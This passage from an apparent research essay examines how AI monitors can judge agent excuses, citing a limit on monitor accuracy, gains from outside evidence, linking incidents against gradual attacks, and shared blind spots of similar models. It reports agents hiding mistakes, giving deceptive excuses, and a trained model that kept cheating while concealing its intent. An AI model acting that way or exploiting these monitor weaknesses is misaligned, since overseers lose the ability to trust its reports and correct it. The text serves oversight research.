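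### Evidence from outside the account

A mathematical limit explains why a cleverer monitor can't always replace more evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied monitors that had to decide whether an assistant had shown one customer another customer's data. Xu measures them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean records approved. For a monitor that sees a single record:

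balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the clean records differ from the leaking ones, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). A monitor's balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the gap between the share of clean records it approves and the share of leaking records it approves. TV is by definition the largest gap that any set of approved records can have, so no monitor's balanced accuracy can exceed ½ + TV/2.

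The same limit applies to excuses. If a deceptive agent's excuses read exactly like honest ones, TV is 0, an excuse has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no monitor, however capable, can beat 50% from the wording alone.

Real monitors also fall well short of the limit. In Xu's easiest cases, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but nine language models averaged only 61%. The models failed mostly because they hadn't been told what to look for. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 59% to 84%.

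Xu then tested what happens when the answer isn't in the record. Someone can test for a leak by changing the other customer's data and repeating the request. If the assistant's answer changes, there is a leak. Models that imagined this second run scored 50%, while models that received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two scored 90%. Models given the correct answer from the company's files scored 68% without a rule for using it and 100% with one. A monitor that receives the mail server's log therefore also needs instructions to look for the file that the colleague says she sent.

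The comparison must be neither too narrow nor too broad. Monitors that compared only the requested item missed nearly 99% of leaks elsewhere in the answer, while those that looked for any difference flagged 76% of clean records. These experiments tested data leaks, using models no newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may need less instruction, but the limit will still apply to them.

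Claude Code's monitor now gets some facts without relying on the agent. For example, before the agent sends code somewhere, the system checks whether the destination is public or private. But the monitor isn't shown the agent's remarks or its tools' results, so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the requests.

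The conversation in which the monitor reads the evidence also matters. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged code much better in a new conversation than in the one where they had written it. Starting a new conversation is easy and loses little as long as the reviewer still gets the facts it needs.

### Joining the incidents

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if someone considers them together. Xu cites work by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks that an AI agent spreads over many small changes to a program. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that only read more of the history. So a monitor needs a way to connect the parts of the history it reads.

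The table compares the options. The figures come from different tasks, so a larger gain in one row doesn't make that option better.

| Option | Tested on | Gain | Main weakness in an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic questions | People | Accuracy of 32% with the worst questions and 73% with the best | Poor questions do harm |
| Judging only checkable details | People | Accuracy from about 51% to 70% | Agents can invent details easily |
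| Outside evidence with a rule for comparing it | Language models | Balanced accuracy from 50% to 90% | Broad comparisons flag harmless differences |
| Review in a new conversation | Language models | AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.99 | Adds no missing evidence |
| Linking incidents | AI monitors | Gradual attacks caught, from 7% to 53% | One innocent fault can cause many incidents |

The case for outside evidence is strongest, because it can expose even a flawless false excuse. Good questions and checkable details help mainly by giving the monitor something to look up. None of these experiments gave judges both true and false excuses for the same contradiction, so how much each option would help with excuses is still a guess.

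### Which human weaknesses would a machine share?

Embarrassment stops many people from challenging an excuse. In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people detect lies better when they worry less about how calling someone a liar will affect a relationship or reputation. This is an opinion article, but its argument fits the behavior of the auditors who saw that a client was risky and left the client alone. A monitor has no friendship to protect, but its training may still make it reluctant to object. The AI agents that worked in teams often found a problem and left it for someone else to handle.

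AI monitors seem less prone to fatigue than people. Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, the monitor blocked about the same share of dangerous commands throughout a session. But session length can cause other problems, and some of Xu's monitors failed on long sessions.

Whether a monitor can use an agent's past excuses depends on how the developers build the system. A computer can store every excuse an agent has given, but a monitor that is shown only the current task has no access to them. The colleague's co-workers would have at least some memory of last month's missing file.

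Copies of one model also share more of their blind spots than people do. Xu asked two leading language models to review an early version of the leak test, and both certified all 40 of its topics as sound. A simple statistical test then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 pairs, which gave the answer away. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. A second opinion from a similar model is therefore a weak check. According to a reply in the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI uses several different monitors, including older models, to review each run, which should help if their mistakes differ.

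### The case for some tolerance

Honest agents make mistakes, and their accounts of those mistakes can also be wrong. Anthropic's list of reasons agents take dangerous actions includes the mistaken belief that a shared resource is only for testing. An agent with that belief might honestly report that it deleted some test data, and the report would contradict the facts. Honest people can also give accounts that seem doubtful. Levine mentions being unable to give a visually detailed account of a real event because of dyslexia and a lack of visual memory. An interviewer who believed only detailed accounts would doubt Levine's even if it were true.

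Anthropic blocks a dangerous action whether the agent was mistaken, overeager or malicious, so the monitor doesn't have to decide which. A monitor can treat excuses the same way, by not relying on an explanation until someone has checked it, without concluding that the agent lied.

Punishing every contradiction could also teach agents to hide them. Suppose overseers find 30% of the mistakes agents hide, and impose the same penalty whether or not the agent admits the mistake. An agent that hides a mistake then receives 30% of the penalty on average, while one that admits it receives the full penalty. Admitting a mistake is better for the agent only if the penalty for a hidden mistake that is found is more than about 3.3 times the penalty for an admitted one. Overseers can achieve that by reducing the penalty for every admission, but agents may then become less careful.

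Some direct evidence shows that penalties can teach a model to hide its intentions. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed the intention. The result may not apply exactly here, because the penalty was for the model's reasoning and not for contradictions in its reports. But an agent that learned to avoid visible contradictions would also be harder to catch, since it would need fewer excuses. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring as depending on the agent as well as the monitor. If agents learn to hide more from a stricter monitor, the additional misbehaviour it misses could outweigh what it catches by rejecting excuses.
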